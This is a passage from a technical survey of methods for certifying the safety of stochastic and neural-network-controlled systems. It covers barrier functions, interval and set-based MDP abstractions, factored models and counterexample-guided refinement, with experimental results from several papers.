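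The program cuts each box across the dimension where the linear bounds vary most, which depends on their slopes as well as the box's width. If a box is 2 units wide in x and 1 in y, and both linear bounds have a slope of 0.1 in x and 3 in y, the program cuts across y, while LongestEdge would cut across x, the wider dimension.

Because β is the largest bound on B's growth in any safe cell, a program only needs to refine the cells where that bound is largest. This makes refinement simpler than in a finite model, where looseness can come from a cell several steps away. But the final bound adds β for every step, wherever the system is. If B can grow by 0.001 in one rarely visited cell and nowhere else, 100 steps still add 0.1 to the bound. A finite model would weight this growth by how likely the system is to visit the cell.

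### What neural barrier functions certified

Mathiesen and colleagues used a network with three hidden layers of 128 units for every system. Training minimises a weighted sum of two terms, the bound γ + βH and the violations of the first two conditions. The weight starts entirely on the bound and gradually shifts to the violations. Both terms are computed over small boxes around the training points, which makes the conditions more likely to hold between the points. If training produces a poor function, the later check gives a loose bound or none, but any bound it gives is still valid.

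They compared the networks with polynomials on three systems. The vehicle's state is its position in a plane and its heading. The table gives the proved upper bounds on the failure probability.

| Barrier function | Linear system, 2 variables | Polynomial system, 2 variables | Vehicle, 3 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, degree 4 | 0.309 | 1 | no useful bound |
| Polynomial, degree 8 | 0.025 | 0.767 | no useful bound |
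| Polynomial, degree 13 | 0.0016 | 0.319 | no useful bound |
| Polynomial, degree 15 | 0.00024 | failed | no useful bound |
| Neural network | 0.00003 | 0.0083 | 0.130 |

The network certified that the vehicle stays safe with at least 87% probability. The polynomial method either ran out of memory or certified 0%. The memory failures depend partly on the computer, which had 16 gigabytes of memory. On the linear system, the degree-15 polynomial is good enough for most purposes and took minutes to find, whereas the network took a few hours to train and check.

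Normally distributed noise can carry a system out of any region that the boxes cover. Mathiesen and colleagues set B to zero outside that region, so a run that leaves it adds nothing to the certificate's bound, even if it would have failed later.

In *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) use a neural network to describe how the system moves, possibly with a network controller built in, and a polynomial as the barrier function. They divide the safe set into cells and bound the network's output in each cell between linear functions. If the resulting bound on the probability of leaving the safe set is too high, they use the condition on the barrier function's growth to find the regions that contribute to the danger, and add small corrections to the controller only there. Unlike splitting a cell, which can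 only tighten the analysis, these corrections can make the system itself safer.

### Two certificates that disagree

Checking how B grows requires a model of the system's motion. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, do without one. They use "barrier certificate" in a looser sense, for a boundary around the states from which a policy seems to behave safely, and they fit two of these boundaries to sampled runs:

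1. Train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, along with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each observed image into a few numbers and can reconstruct the image from them.
2. Run the policy 1,000 times and label each run safe or unsafe.
3. Fit a strict boundary and a generous one, both linear functions of the compressed numbers.
4. Find states inside the generous boundary but outside the strict one, and look up the starting states of the runs that led to them or to similar states.
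5. Continue training from those starting states, then fit the boundaries again.

The strict and generous boundaries come with a lower and an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe run. Prashant and Easwaran used CartPole and Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, to compare further training on the disputed states with the same amount of other training.

| Training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
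| First phase only | 0.11–0.41 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Then disputed states | 0.09–0.18 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Then ordinary training | 0.20–0.45 | 0.21–0.43 |
| Then an adversarial curriculum | 0.09–0.24 | 0.10–0.19 |

The disputed states play the same role as undecided cells, but this method changes the policy as well as the analysis. On CartPole, the new upper limit is below the old lower limit, so the retrained policy is safer if both ranges are right. On Ant, the two ranges overlap, and the narrower range could come from a safer policy, a better fit or both.

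The guarantee is statistical, with a stated confidence of 99.9%, and it assumes that runs in use will resemble the sampled ones. That confidence may be too high, because Prashant and Easwaran's formula leaves out a factor in the theorem they cite for it. If 50 of 1,000 runs break the constraints and the boundary has 11 adjustable parameters, their formula gives a limit of 0.089. The theorem also multiplies the chance of error by the number of ways of choosing 50 items out of 60, which raises the limit to about 0.135.

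### What separate intervals lose

A finite model can also give tighter bounds without smaller cells if it describes the possible next states more exactly. Suppose the system is in a cell where the wind blows left or right, each with probability 0.5. If it blows left, the system lands in either cell A or cell B, which are both failure cells, and if it blows right, the system lands in either C or D, which are both safe. The failure probability is therefore exactly 0.5.

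An interval MDP records a separate range for each landing cell. The system may or may not land in A when the wind blows left, so A's range is [0, 0.5], and the other three cells have the same range. The worst choice within these ranges gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, so the upper bound on failure is 1. The best choice gives C and D all the probability, so the lower bound is 0. The intervals have lost the fact that A and B share a single 0.5 between them. (This takes at least four landing cells. With three, the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 rules out the impossible combinations.)

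Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, keep this fact by recording transitions to sets of cells. In the example, the model moves to {A, B} or {C, D}, each with probability 0.5, and only then to the worst cell in that set. The failure bound is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5.

Katz and colleagues' formula for aircraft does the same for each combination of accelerations. Gracia and Lahijanian extend the approach to continuous noise by dividing the noise into pieces and treating each piece as an outcome. They prove that their bounds are never looser than the interval model's when both use the same cells and pieces of noise.

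They also considered keeping the intervals and adding limits on the total probability of groups of cells. Six cells in a row could be grouped as 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, but if a piece of noise lands across the border between cells 4 and 5, no group contains it. Overlapping groups can contain it, but each update then requires solving a linear program for every cell and action. With transitions to sets, each update only requires finding the worst cell in each set.

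### More cells or better transitions

Gracia and Lahijanian measured the average gap between the lower and upper bounds on the probability that a system reaches a goal without entering a forbidden region. On the vehicle problems, they also used the program to choose the controller. The times cover building and solving the model.

| System | Cells | Pieces of noise | Gap, intervals | Time | Gap, sets | Time |
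|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 2 variables | 901 | 145 | 0.156 | 0.9 min | 0.083 | 0.8 min |
| Vehicle, 2 variables | 2,026 | 145 | 0.064 | 2.8 min | 0.033 | 1.8 min |
| Vehicle, 2 variables | 3,601 | 145 | 0.064 | 9.1 min | 0.027 | 3.0 min |
| Vehicle, 2 variables | 5,626 | 145 | 0.048 | 19.3 min | 0.020 | 5.1 min |
| Vehicle, 3 variables | 27,001 | 37 | 0.885 | 7.5 min | 0.558 | 11.9 min |
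| Vehicle, 3 variables | 27,001 | 101 | 0.497 | 13.3 min | 0.260 | 27.9 min |
| Temperature in 4 rooms | 20,737 | 257 | 0.150 | 1.9 min | 0.021 | 7.4 min |

On the vehicle with two variables, increasing the number of cells from 2,026 to 3,601 more than tripled the time the interval model took and didn't reduce its gap. Using sets instead of intervals gave a smaller gap with 2,026 cells than intervals gave with 5,626, in less than a tenth of the time.

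With more variables, sets took longer than intervals because each landing region touches more cells and neighbouring regions overlap more. Sets also used more memory in most of these tests, for example 0.54 gigabytes against 0.20 for the four rooms. The extra time was still worthwhile for the four rooms because the gap fell by a factor of seven. Cutting the noise more finely also reduced the gap. On the vehicle with three variables, using 101 pieces instead of 37 more than halved the gap for sets, with the same number of cells.

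The overlapping groups were between intervals and sets in accuracy but much slower. For the three-variable vehicle with 37 pieces of noise, solving the model took almost six hours and left a gap of 0.740. With more pieces, it didn't finish within the six-hour limit.

### When refinement is certain to work

The interval model made no progress between 2,026 and 3,601 cells, so it is unclear whether smaller cells always help eventually. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) gives a condition under which they do. For each cell and action, the model allows a set of next-state distributions. The distance between two of these distributions is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. If the largest such distance within any set shrinks to zero along with the cells, the lower and upper bounds both converge to the true best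 probability for any fixed number of steps.

Transitions to sets meet this condition because two allowed distributions differ only in how they distribute probability within each landing region, and these regions shrink as the cells and the pieces of noise shrink. A program that keeps refining will therefore reach any required gap in finite time, although the theorem doesn't give the number of cells needed.

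Intervals built from landing regions don't always meet it. The proof uses a system that reaches its goal in one step with probability 0.5 and moves nearby states further apart. However small the cells are, every landing region is larger than a cell, so it touches at least two cells and no cell contains all of it. All the lower ends are therefore 0. Each piece of noise counts towards the upper end of every cell it may reach, so the upper ends for the goal cells add up to at least 1, twice the true probability. The bounds therefore stay at 0 and 1 however much the cells are refined, as in the example with four cells.

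In an experiment on regulating a room's temperature over 20 steps, the gap with sets was within 2% after eight refinements, when the model had 1,280 cells and 256 pieces of noise. The gap with intervals didn't improve.

The negative result doesn't apply to all interval models. If the noise has a simple form, such as a normal distribution added to the position, a program can compute the exact range of each transition probability, and the bounds converge. For example, every cut narrowed the interval for the earlier cell, which had a failure probability between 0.023 and 0.159. Gracia and Lahijanian proved the negative result only for uniform grids, though they expect the same problem with uneven ones.

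The positive result requires every cell to shrink, so it doesn't cover a rule that permanently leaves some cells large, as Katz and colleagues' thresholds do. It also assumes that the next state has a bounded probability density and, for a given action, changes only slightly when the current state does. The aircraft model has nine separate outcomes per second instead of a density, and a fixed network's advice can jump between neighbouring states. Convergence for that kind of system would need a separate proof.

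### Storing each coordinate separately

None of this changes how the number of cells grows with the number of variables. A model with κ cells along each of n variables has κⁿ cells, and it must also store transition probabilities for up to κ²ⁿ pairs of a starting and a landing cell. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) reduces this storage by keeping a separate range of probabilities for each coordinate of the next state. The probability of landing in a box is then the product over its coordinates. For each action, this takes 2nκⁿ⁺¹ numbers instead of 2κ²ⁿ. With four variables and ten cells along each, that is 800,000 numbers instead of 200 million, but the model still has 10,000 cells.

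Modeling each coordinate separately can also tighten the bounds. Suppose the system moves left with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and, independently, down with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and it fails if it lands at the lower left or the upper right. An ordinary interval model gives each of the four landing cells a range of [0.16, 0.36] and allows a failure probability as high as 0.68. The factored model allows only combinations that come from a single pair of left and down probabilities, so the failure probability is at most 0.52.

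The method requires the noise in each coordinate to be independent of the noise in the others. The aircraft model doesn't meet this requirement, because the ownship's acceleration changes both its vertical rate and the relative altitude. One could replace the relative altitude with the relative altitude minus half the difference between the intruder's and the ownship's vertical rates. The accelerations then cancel out, but the failure set becomes slanted, so boxes fit it less well.

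Nazeri and colleagues estimate the ranges from observed transitions, without assuming that the system's motion is known. They do need a known limit on how much a change in the current state can change the next one. If the system landed at 3.0, and the limit implies that no other starting point in the cell could have led to a landing more than 0.2 away under the same noise, the landing region is [2.8, 3.2]. The program counts how many of these regions lie inside each slice of a coordinate and how many touch it, then turns the counts into ranges, so the final bound is statistical. With fewer ranges to estimate, each one can use a larger share of the permitted error.

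Nazeri and colleagues tested their method on five systems with up to four variables. They report certified probabilities up to 25 percentage points higher than those of an ordinary interval model built from the same data, with up to 23 times less memory. However, the method counts the regions that touch each slice. The same construction can keep interval bounds from tightening, so smaller cells may not always help here either.

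### Comparing the costs

Over unlimited time, a finite model's finished bounds are a barrier function with β = 0, because they are never negative, equal 1 on failure cells, and never increase in expectation after a step. For a fixed number of steps, there is one such function for each number of steps remaining. Unlike barrier functions in general, these functions must be constant within each cell. For the robot, no function that is constant on metre-wide cells works, while the smooth function 9^(−2x) gives a bound of 1/81 without a grid.

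A finite model computes a value for each cell by repeated updates, which need no training, but it has to store all these values and either store or recompute the transitions between cells. A program that checks a barrier function needs less memory because it can treat each cell separately and discard it once it no longer matters, but someone has to find a good function first. Mathiesen and colleagues took a few hours to find and check one, even with two variables. Gracia and Lahijanian's models with sets took less than half an hour in all the tests above, but the two groups used different systems and computers.

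In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian write that barrier methods give looser bounds than finite models and often work only for a limited number of steps. Their experiments don't include a barrier function, and Mathiesen and colleagues compared their neural barrier functions only with polynomial ones, so neither set of results shows whether barrier functions or finite models give tighter bounds for the same computing time. The number of variables limits both methods, because proving a barrier function's conditions also requires dividing the space into cells. Mathiesen and colleagues used a grid of 320 by 320 cells to plot the proved bounds on their barrier function for the polynomial system. The same resolution with four variables would take about 10 billion cells.

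## 2022 to 2026: Counterexamples that show where an abstraction is too coarse

A program can begin with two or three cells instead of a fine grid, try to prove the requirement, and use a failed proof to choose the next split. Suppose a system on a track starts at position 0, steps to position 1 and stays there. Position 3 is a failure, and positions 1 and 2 share a cell. A system at position 2 would step to position 3, so the abstract model contains a path from the start into the cell and from the cell to failure. The real system can't follow this path because it enters the cell at position 1 and never reaches position 2. The violation is a false alarm, and splitting the cell between positions 1 and 2 removes it.

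Clarke and others introduced this procedure, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), in 2000 for systems without probabilities. A counterexample is a behaviour that breaks the requirement, here a path from a start state to failure. Katz and colleagues' numerical tests may split cells that almost no encounters pass through, whereas CEGAR splits cells only to remove a false alarm.

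In predicate abstraction, the program keeps a list of conditions, such as x + y ≤ 1, and two states share a cell if they satisfy exactly the same ones. A new condition splits every cell that its boundary crosses. The boundary can lie at any angle, so the cells are often not boxes. With n conditions there are at most 2ⁿ cells, however many variables the system has.

### Violations made of several paths

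When a requirement limits the probability of failure, a single path to failure may not be probable enough to exceed the limit. *Probabilistic CEGAR* (Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, 2008) therefore treats a violation as a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. The program collects these paths in order of decreasing probability. It can find them with a shortest-path search, because if a step with probability p has length −ln p, the most probable path is the shortest one.

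Such a violation can be false because one of the paths is impossible. In the paper's small example, a counter i starts at 0 and the number N is greater than 2. The most probable path in the abstract model has probability 0.81 and takes the counter from 0 to N in two steps. After one step i is 1, which is less than N − 1, but the rest of the path requires i to be at least N − 1. The model's bound was 1 until the verification program added the condition i < N − 1, which separates the two cases and lets the program prove the required limit of 0.3.

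A violation can also be false when every path in it is possible. Suppose the limit on the failure probability is 0.5 and a start cell contains the states x = 0 to x = 9. Two paths lead from this cell to failure, each with probability 0.3, so the abstract model gives 0.6. But the first path is only possible from x ≤ 3 and the second only from x ≥ 6. No start state allows both, so the true failure probability is at most 0.3. Bacci and Parker's bound for the cart was too high for the same reason, and their program halved the starting box to deal with it. Hermanns and colleagues look for a condition that separates the start states of the two paths, such as x ≤ 4.

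The program searches for the start state whose possible paths, among those collected so far, have the highest combined probability, which in this example is 0.3. It must also allow for paths it hasn't collected yet. If the abstract model's full failure probability is 0.65, the uncollected paths have probability 0.05. The real failure probability is then at most 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35, so the alarm is false. If the full probability is 0.85, the uncollected paths have probability 0.25. The real failure probability could then be as high as 0.55, and the program has to collect more paths before it can decide.

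Hermanns and colleagues tested this on communication protocols. For one wireless protocol, the model checker PRISM built 12.6 million states and took 2,024 seconds, while their program needed 771,000 states and 306 seconds. On an easier requirement for the same protocol, raising the highest value of a waiting counter from 5 to 6 more than doubled the size of PRISM's model but didn't change the size of theirs. Counter values above 3 didn't affect the maximum probability, so refinement never separated them. PRISM was faster on a file-transfer protocol (26 seconds against 91), apparently because most of that model's detail mattered and refinement had to add it back.

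### False alarms caused by the network

In 2022, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann applied predicate abstraction to neural policies, without probabilities, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. Their abstract model contains only the transitions that the network chooses, which leaves out states that the policy never reaches. They wrote by hand the conditions that divide the states into cells, and the running time was lowest with a moderate number of conditions. Having too few makes the cells so large that it is hard to determine what the network does in them, while the number of cells grows very large if there are too many.

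Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, use CEGAR to find the conditions automatically. They had to handle a new kind of false alarm, in which the system could follow a path but the network never chooses the action that the path requires. Suppose a path enters a cell at x = 2, where the network chooses "left". The path then continues with "right", which the abstract model allows because the network chooses "right" at x = 7 in the same cell. The program adds the condition x < 7, which separates the two states.

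The program also traces the condition back along the path. If the previous action added 1 to x, then x < 7 after the action means x < 6 before it, so it adds x < 6. Otherwise, an earlier cell could still lead to both sides of the cut.

If the network actually switches at x = 5, then x = 5 and x = 6 are still on the wrong side and may cause another false alarm. The researchers describe finding the exact boundary as an open challenge. They also tried separating x = 2 from every other state, which was faster on some easy problems but solved three fewer overall.

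Of 27 policies for planning puzzles, the program proved 14 safe, found violations in 6 and left 7 undecided after 12 hours. The general verifier nuXmv also found violations in the same 6, but none of its methods proved a policy safe. Progress usually stopped at around 80 conditions, although two of the proofs used more than 120.

### Four reasons for a false alarm

In 2026, Vinzent and colleagues, by then including Hermanns, combined the two methods. A state in their systems is a list of whole numbers, each within fixed limits. An action has a few possible outcomes with known probabilities. If the model doesn't determine which of several transitions an action triggers, they assume the worst one. The requirement limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from any start state.

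The program works like this:

1. Start with one condition, which separates unsafe states from all others.
2. Build the abstract model of the policy and find the start cell and the choices that give the highest failure probability.
3. If this probability is within the limit, report that the policy is safe.
4. Otherwise, collect paths to failure and check whether the real system can produce enough of them from a single start state.
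5. If it can, report that the policy is unsafe. If it can't, add conditions and go back to step 2.

Step 4 can uncover four kinds of false alarm:

| Cause | Depends on the network? | What the new conditions separate |
|---|---|---|
| A path is impossible | No | States that can continue along the path from states that can't |
| The paths need different start states | No | Start states of different paths |
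| A path needs an action that the network doesn't choose | Yes | A state where the network chooses the action from one where it doesn't |
| Each path is possible under the network, but not all from one start state | Yes | Start states of different paths |

The program first makes the checks that don't involve the network, because they take less computation. The last kind of false alarm is new. In the example with two paths, suppose the system could follow either path from x = 5, but the network chooses the actions for the first only when x ≤ 3 and for the second only when x ≥ 6. Each path is then possible with the network, and both are possible from one start state without it, so the program finds the error only when it checks all the paths together with the network.

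To fix it, the program finds one start state for each path, perhaps x = 2 and x = 7, and adds the condition x ≤ 2. The cell from x = 3 to x = 9 still allows both paths, so the next round might find x = 3 and x = 8 and add x ≤ 3. Every start cell then allows only one path, and the bound falls to 0.3.

The check for this fourth kind is a shortcut that can miss real violations. The program first ignores the network and finds the set of paths with the highest total probability from a single start state. It then checks whether the network allows all of them from one start state. Suppose there are three paths of probability 0.3 each, and the network allows only two of them together. The real failure probability is 0.6, which is above the limit of 0.5, but the check fails because the network doesn't allow all three. The program then refines the model even though the violation was real.

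This wastes time but can't produce a wrong answer. The program reports "unsafe" only when it has a start state from which the network allows enough failing paths, and "safe" only when the abstract model, which includes everything the policy can do, stays within the limit.

The program always terminates, because each refinement separates at least two states that shared a cell, and there are finitely many states. But in the worst case it would separate all of them, and these problems have too many states even to list. A model with loops can also have infinitely many paths to failure, so the program stops collecting paths once their total probability exceeds the limit and the least probable one has a probability below 1 in 100,000.

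### Narrowing both bounds together

A user may want to know the failure probability itself, not just whether it is below a limit. The abstract model's highest failure probability is an upper bound. The total probability of failing paths that the network allows from one start state is a lower bound, which MOSAIC lacked.

Vinzent and colleagues narrow the gap between the two bounds by moving the limit in steps of 0.05. When the program finds real paths, it raises the lower bound to their total and the limit to at least that level. When it finds a false alarm, it refines the model, which may reduce the upper bound. If the upper bound falls to the limit or below, the program lowers the limit. It keeps all its conditions throughout and stops when the bounds are at most 0.05 apart.

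Suppose the true probability is 0.4. The program starts with bounds of 0 and 1 and a limit of 0. It finds real paths with a total probability of 0.2, then more that raise the total, and with it the lower bound, to 0.38, so the limit rises to 0.4. The next violation is false. One refinement lowers the upper bound to 0.6, and another lowers it to 0.42. The gap between the bounds is now 0.04, and the program stops.

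This search often takes about as long as checking a single limit. For one policy, the search took 1,145 seconds to reach a limit of 0.5, while checking only that limit took 399 seconds. For another, the search proved the same limit in 2,056 seconds, but the direct check ran out of time or memory.

### Thirty-two policies

The tests used three planning problems with random accidents. In the first, a policy stacks blocks that may drop onto the table, and it fails if too many blocks are on the table. In the second, it slides puzzle tiles, which may slip into a forbidden position. In the third, it drives a truck that may drop a package when carrying more than one. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. Each of the 32 runs had 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory.

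| Result | Policies | Final bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, upper bound below 1 | 6 | From 0.17–0.19 to 0.37–0.41 |
| Finished, lower bound at least 0.95 | 10 | Upper bound still 1 |
| Unfinished, gap below 0.3 | 5 | Gaps of 0.08 to 0.27 |
| Unfinished, larger gap | 11 | Upper bound still 1 |

The program finished on 16 of the 32 policies. For ten of those, it showed that the policy is almost certain to fail from its worst start state. This is useful because simulation might never try that state, but an upper bound of 1 is true of any policy. Including unfinished runs, the upper bound fell below 1 for nine policies. All nine stack blocks, and eight of them handle only four blocks. The program proved no useful upper bound for the tile puzzle or truck policies.

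Larger networks can take much longer. In one series with four blocks, the program took 18 seconds with layers of 16 units, 33 seconds with 32 and over two hours with 64. The three policies were trained separately, so some of the difference may come from how they behave.

Vinzent and colleagues also translated the problems for five general probabilistic model checkers: PRISM, STORM, ePMC, MODEST and PET. These tools don't accept neural networks as input, so the researchers encoded each network as part of the system. STORM solved one problem in 180 seconds, which the specialised program solved in less than 80. In every other case, the general tools ran out of time or memory. The encodings were simple, and for some tools the researchers had to round the network's numbers, so better encodings might improve the results.

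### When there are too many paths

Analysing counterexamples took more than half the running time on six policies, and five of these runs didn't finish. On eight policies, the program had to collect over 10,000 paths. On the truck problems, though, nearly all the time spent on counterexamples went into checking whether the network allows individual paths.

Even simple systems can produce large sets of paths. Suppose a system fails with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise has one of two harmless outcomes, each with probability 0.45. One path fails at the first step, two fail at the second, four at the third and so on. It takes 101 paths for their combined probability to exceed 0.5, and about 3.9 million for it to exceed 0.9. Value iteration avoids this problem because it computes one number per state instead of listing paths.

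The problem was worst for policies with a filter that removes impossible actions before the network's choice takes effect. The filter makes training easier, but 9 of the 13 runs with it didn't finish, compared with 7 of the 19 without it. The researchers suggest that storing sets of paths more compactly might help.

One alternative is to remove impossible or harmless paths without calculating their probabilities. *Structural Abstraction and Refinement for Probabilistic Programs* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for ordinary programs that make random choices. In its example, Alice wins a game immediately if she wins the first coin toss. Otherwise Bob chooses how many more times to toss the coin, and he wins if any of those tosses comes up heads. The first model keeps the program's branches and probabilities but ignores what its instructions do, so it includes a path on which Bob wins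 even after Alice wins the first toss. The bound on his chance of winning is therefore 1.

An ordinary, non-probabilistic verifier then rules out two families of paths, those where no toss ever comes up heads and those where the game continues although no tosses are left. Without these paths, Bob can win only if the first toss goes his way, so the bound falls to 0.5, the best possible. The method solved more than twice as many test problems as the leading tools. The test problems were ordinary programs, so the results don't show how well the method would handle a network's decisions.

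Another option is to count improbable paths as undecided without exploring them. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) applies this to a small GPT-2 language model that plans manufacturing steps for a part. The program builds a tree of the model's possible outputs and cuts off any next word or symbol with a probability below 0.5%, as well as any output whose total probability becomes too small. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the branches it cuts off. To narrow the gap, the program restores the branches that the model is most likely to reach. A branch with probability 0.4% adds 0.2 percentage points to the gap if the text before it has probability 50%, but only 0.004 points if that text has probability 1%.

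Spieker and colleagues describe this as CEGAR-style refinement, but it doesn't involve false alarms. It is closer to Boetius and colleagues' rule of always splitting the most probable undecided cells. One version of the language model had perfect accuracy on its test set, yet over 9% of its probability went to outputs that never appear when the model always picks the most probable next word but can appear when it samples words at random.

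### Whole numbers and small networks

The largest networks that Vinzent and colleagues tested had 128 hidden units, about as many as each aircraft network. But the aircraft problem has continuous variables, which the researchers leave to future work. Their proof of termination depends on having finitely many states. With continuous variables, a program could keep separating one point from another forever, as in the cell where the failure probability crossed 0.1 and a small undecided piece always remained.

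Rounding the aircraft's altitude and speed to whole numbers would restore termination, but the certificate would apply only to the rounded system. To cover the real system, the analysis would have to include every state that rounds to the same numbers, which brings back the worst-case landing cells. Like Katz and colleagues' method, this one requires each action to have a finite number of outcomes. The tests therefore do not show whether counterexamples would lead to better splits than numerical tests in a physical control problem.

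### Counterexamples as training exercises

A real counterexample can also help to improve the policy. Jin and colleagues retrain a network on finer cells after a failed proof, but they need a model of the environment. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, start without one and use counterexamples to reduce the number of accidents during training:

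1. The learning program explores the real environment and records its moves, while a statistical test monitors how often it reaches an unsafe state.
2. If this happens too often, exploration stops. The recorded moves become an abstract model, with boxes around the unsafe states found so far.
3. A solver finds small parts of this model in which the failure probability exceeds the limit.
4. Each part becomes a simulation that replays recorded moves and gives a penalty for reaching an unsafe state.
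5. After practising in these simulations, the program returns to the real environment.

If no recorded move matches a step in the simulation, the program discards that run, so it doesn't learn from a path it can't reproduce. The average time to solve for a counterexample ranged from 0.08 to 3.9 seconds, depending on the task.

They compared this with standard training (Q-learning or its neural network version, DQN) on four navigation tasks. The table gives the share of training runs without an accident, averaged over ten repetitions.

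| Task | Standard training | With counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.299 | 0.572 |
| Slippery frozen lake | 0.339 | 0.443 |
| Grid with continuous positions | 0.548 | 0.687 |
| Mars rover | 0.681 | 0.775 |

The share of safe runs rose by an average of 40.3% in relative terms. Ji and Filieri describe this figure as the average reduction in safety violations, but the same table shows that the number of unsafe runs fell by about 29% on average. On the two tasks where an earlier method for safer exploration also applied, the share of safe runs was 29.1% higher than with that method. The rewards were similar to those of standard training, except on the Mars rover task, where they fell from 0.947 to 0.86.

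The abstract model treats every unvisited state as safe, so this isn't a certificate. Parti-game made a similar assumption, that untried moves would succeed. The assumption encourages exploration, but it means the program can learn to avoid a danger only after running into it.
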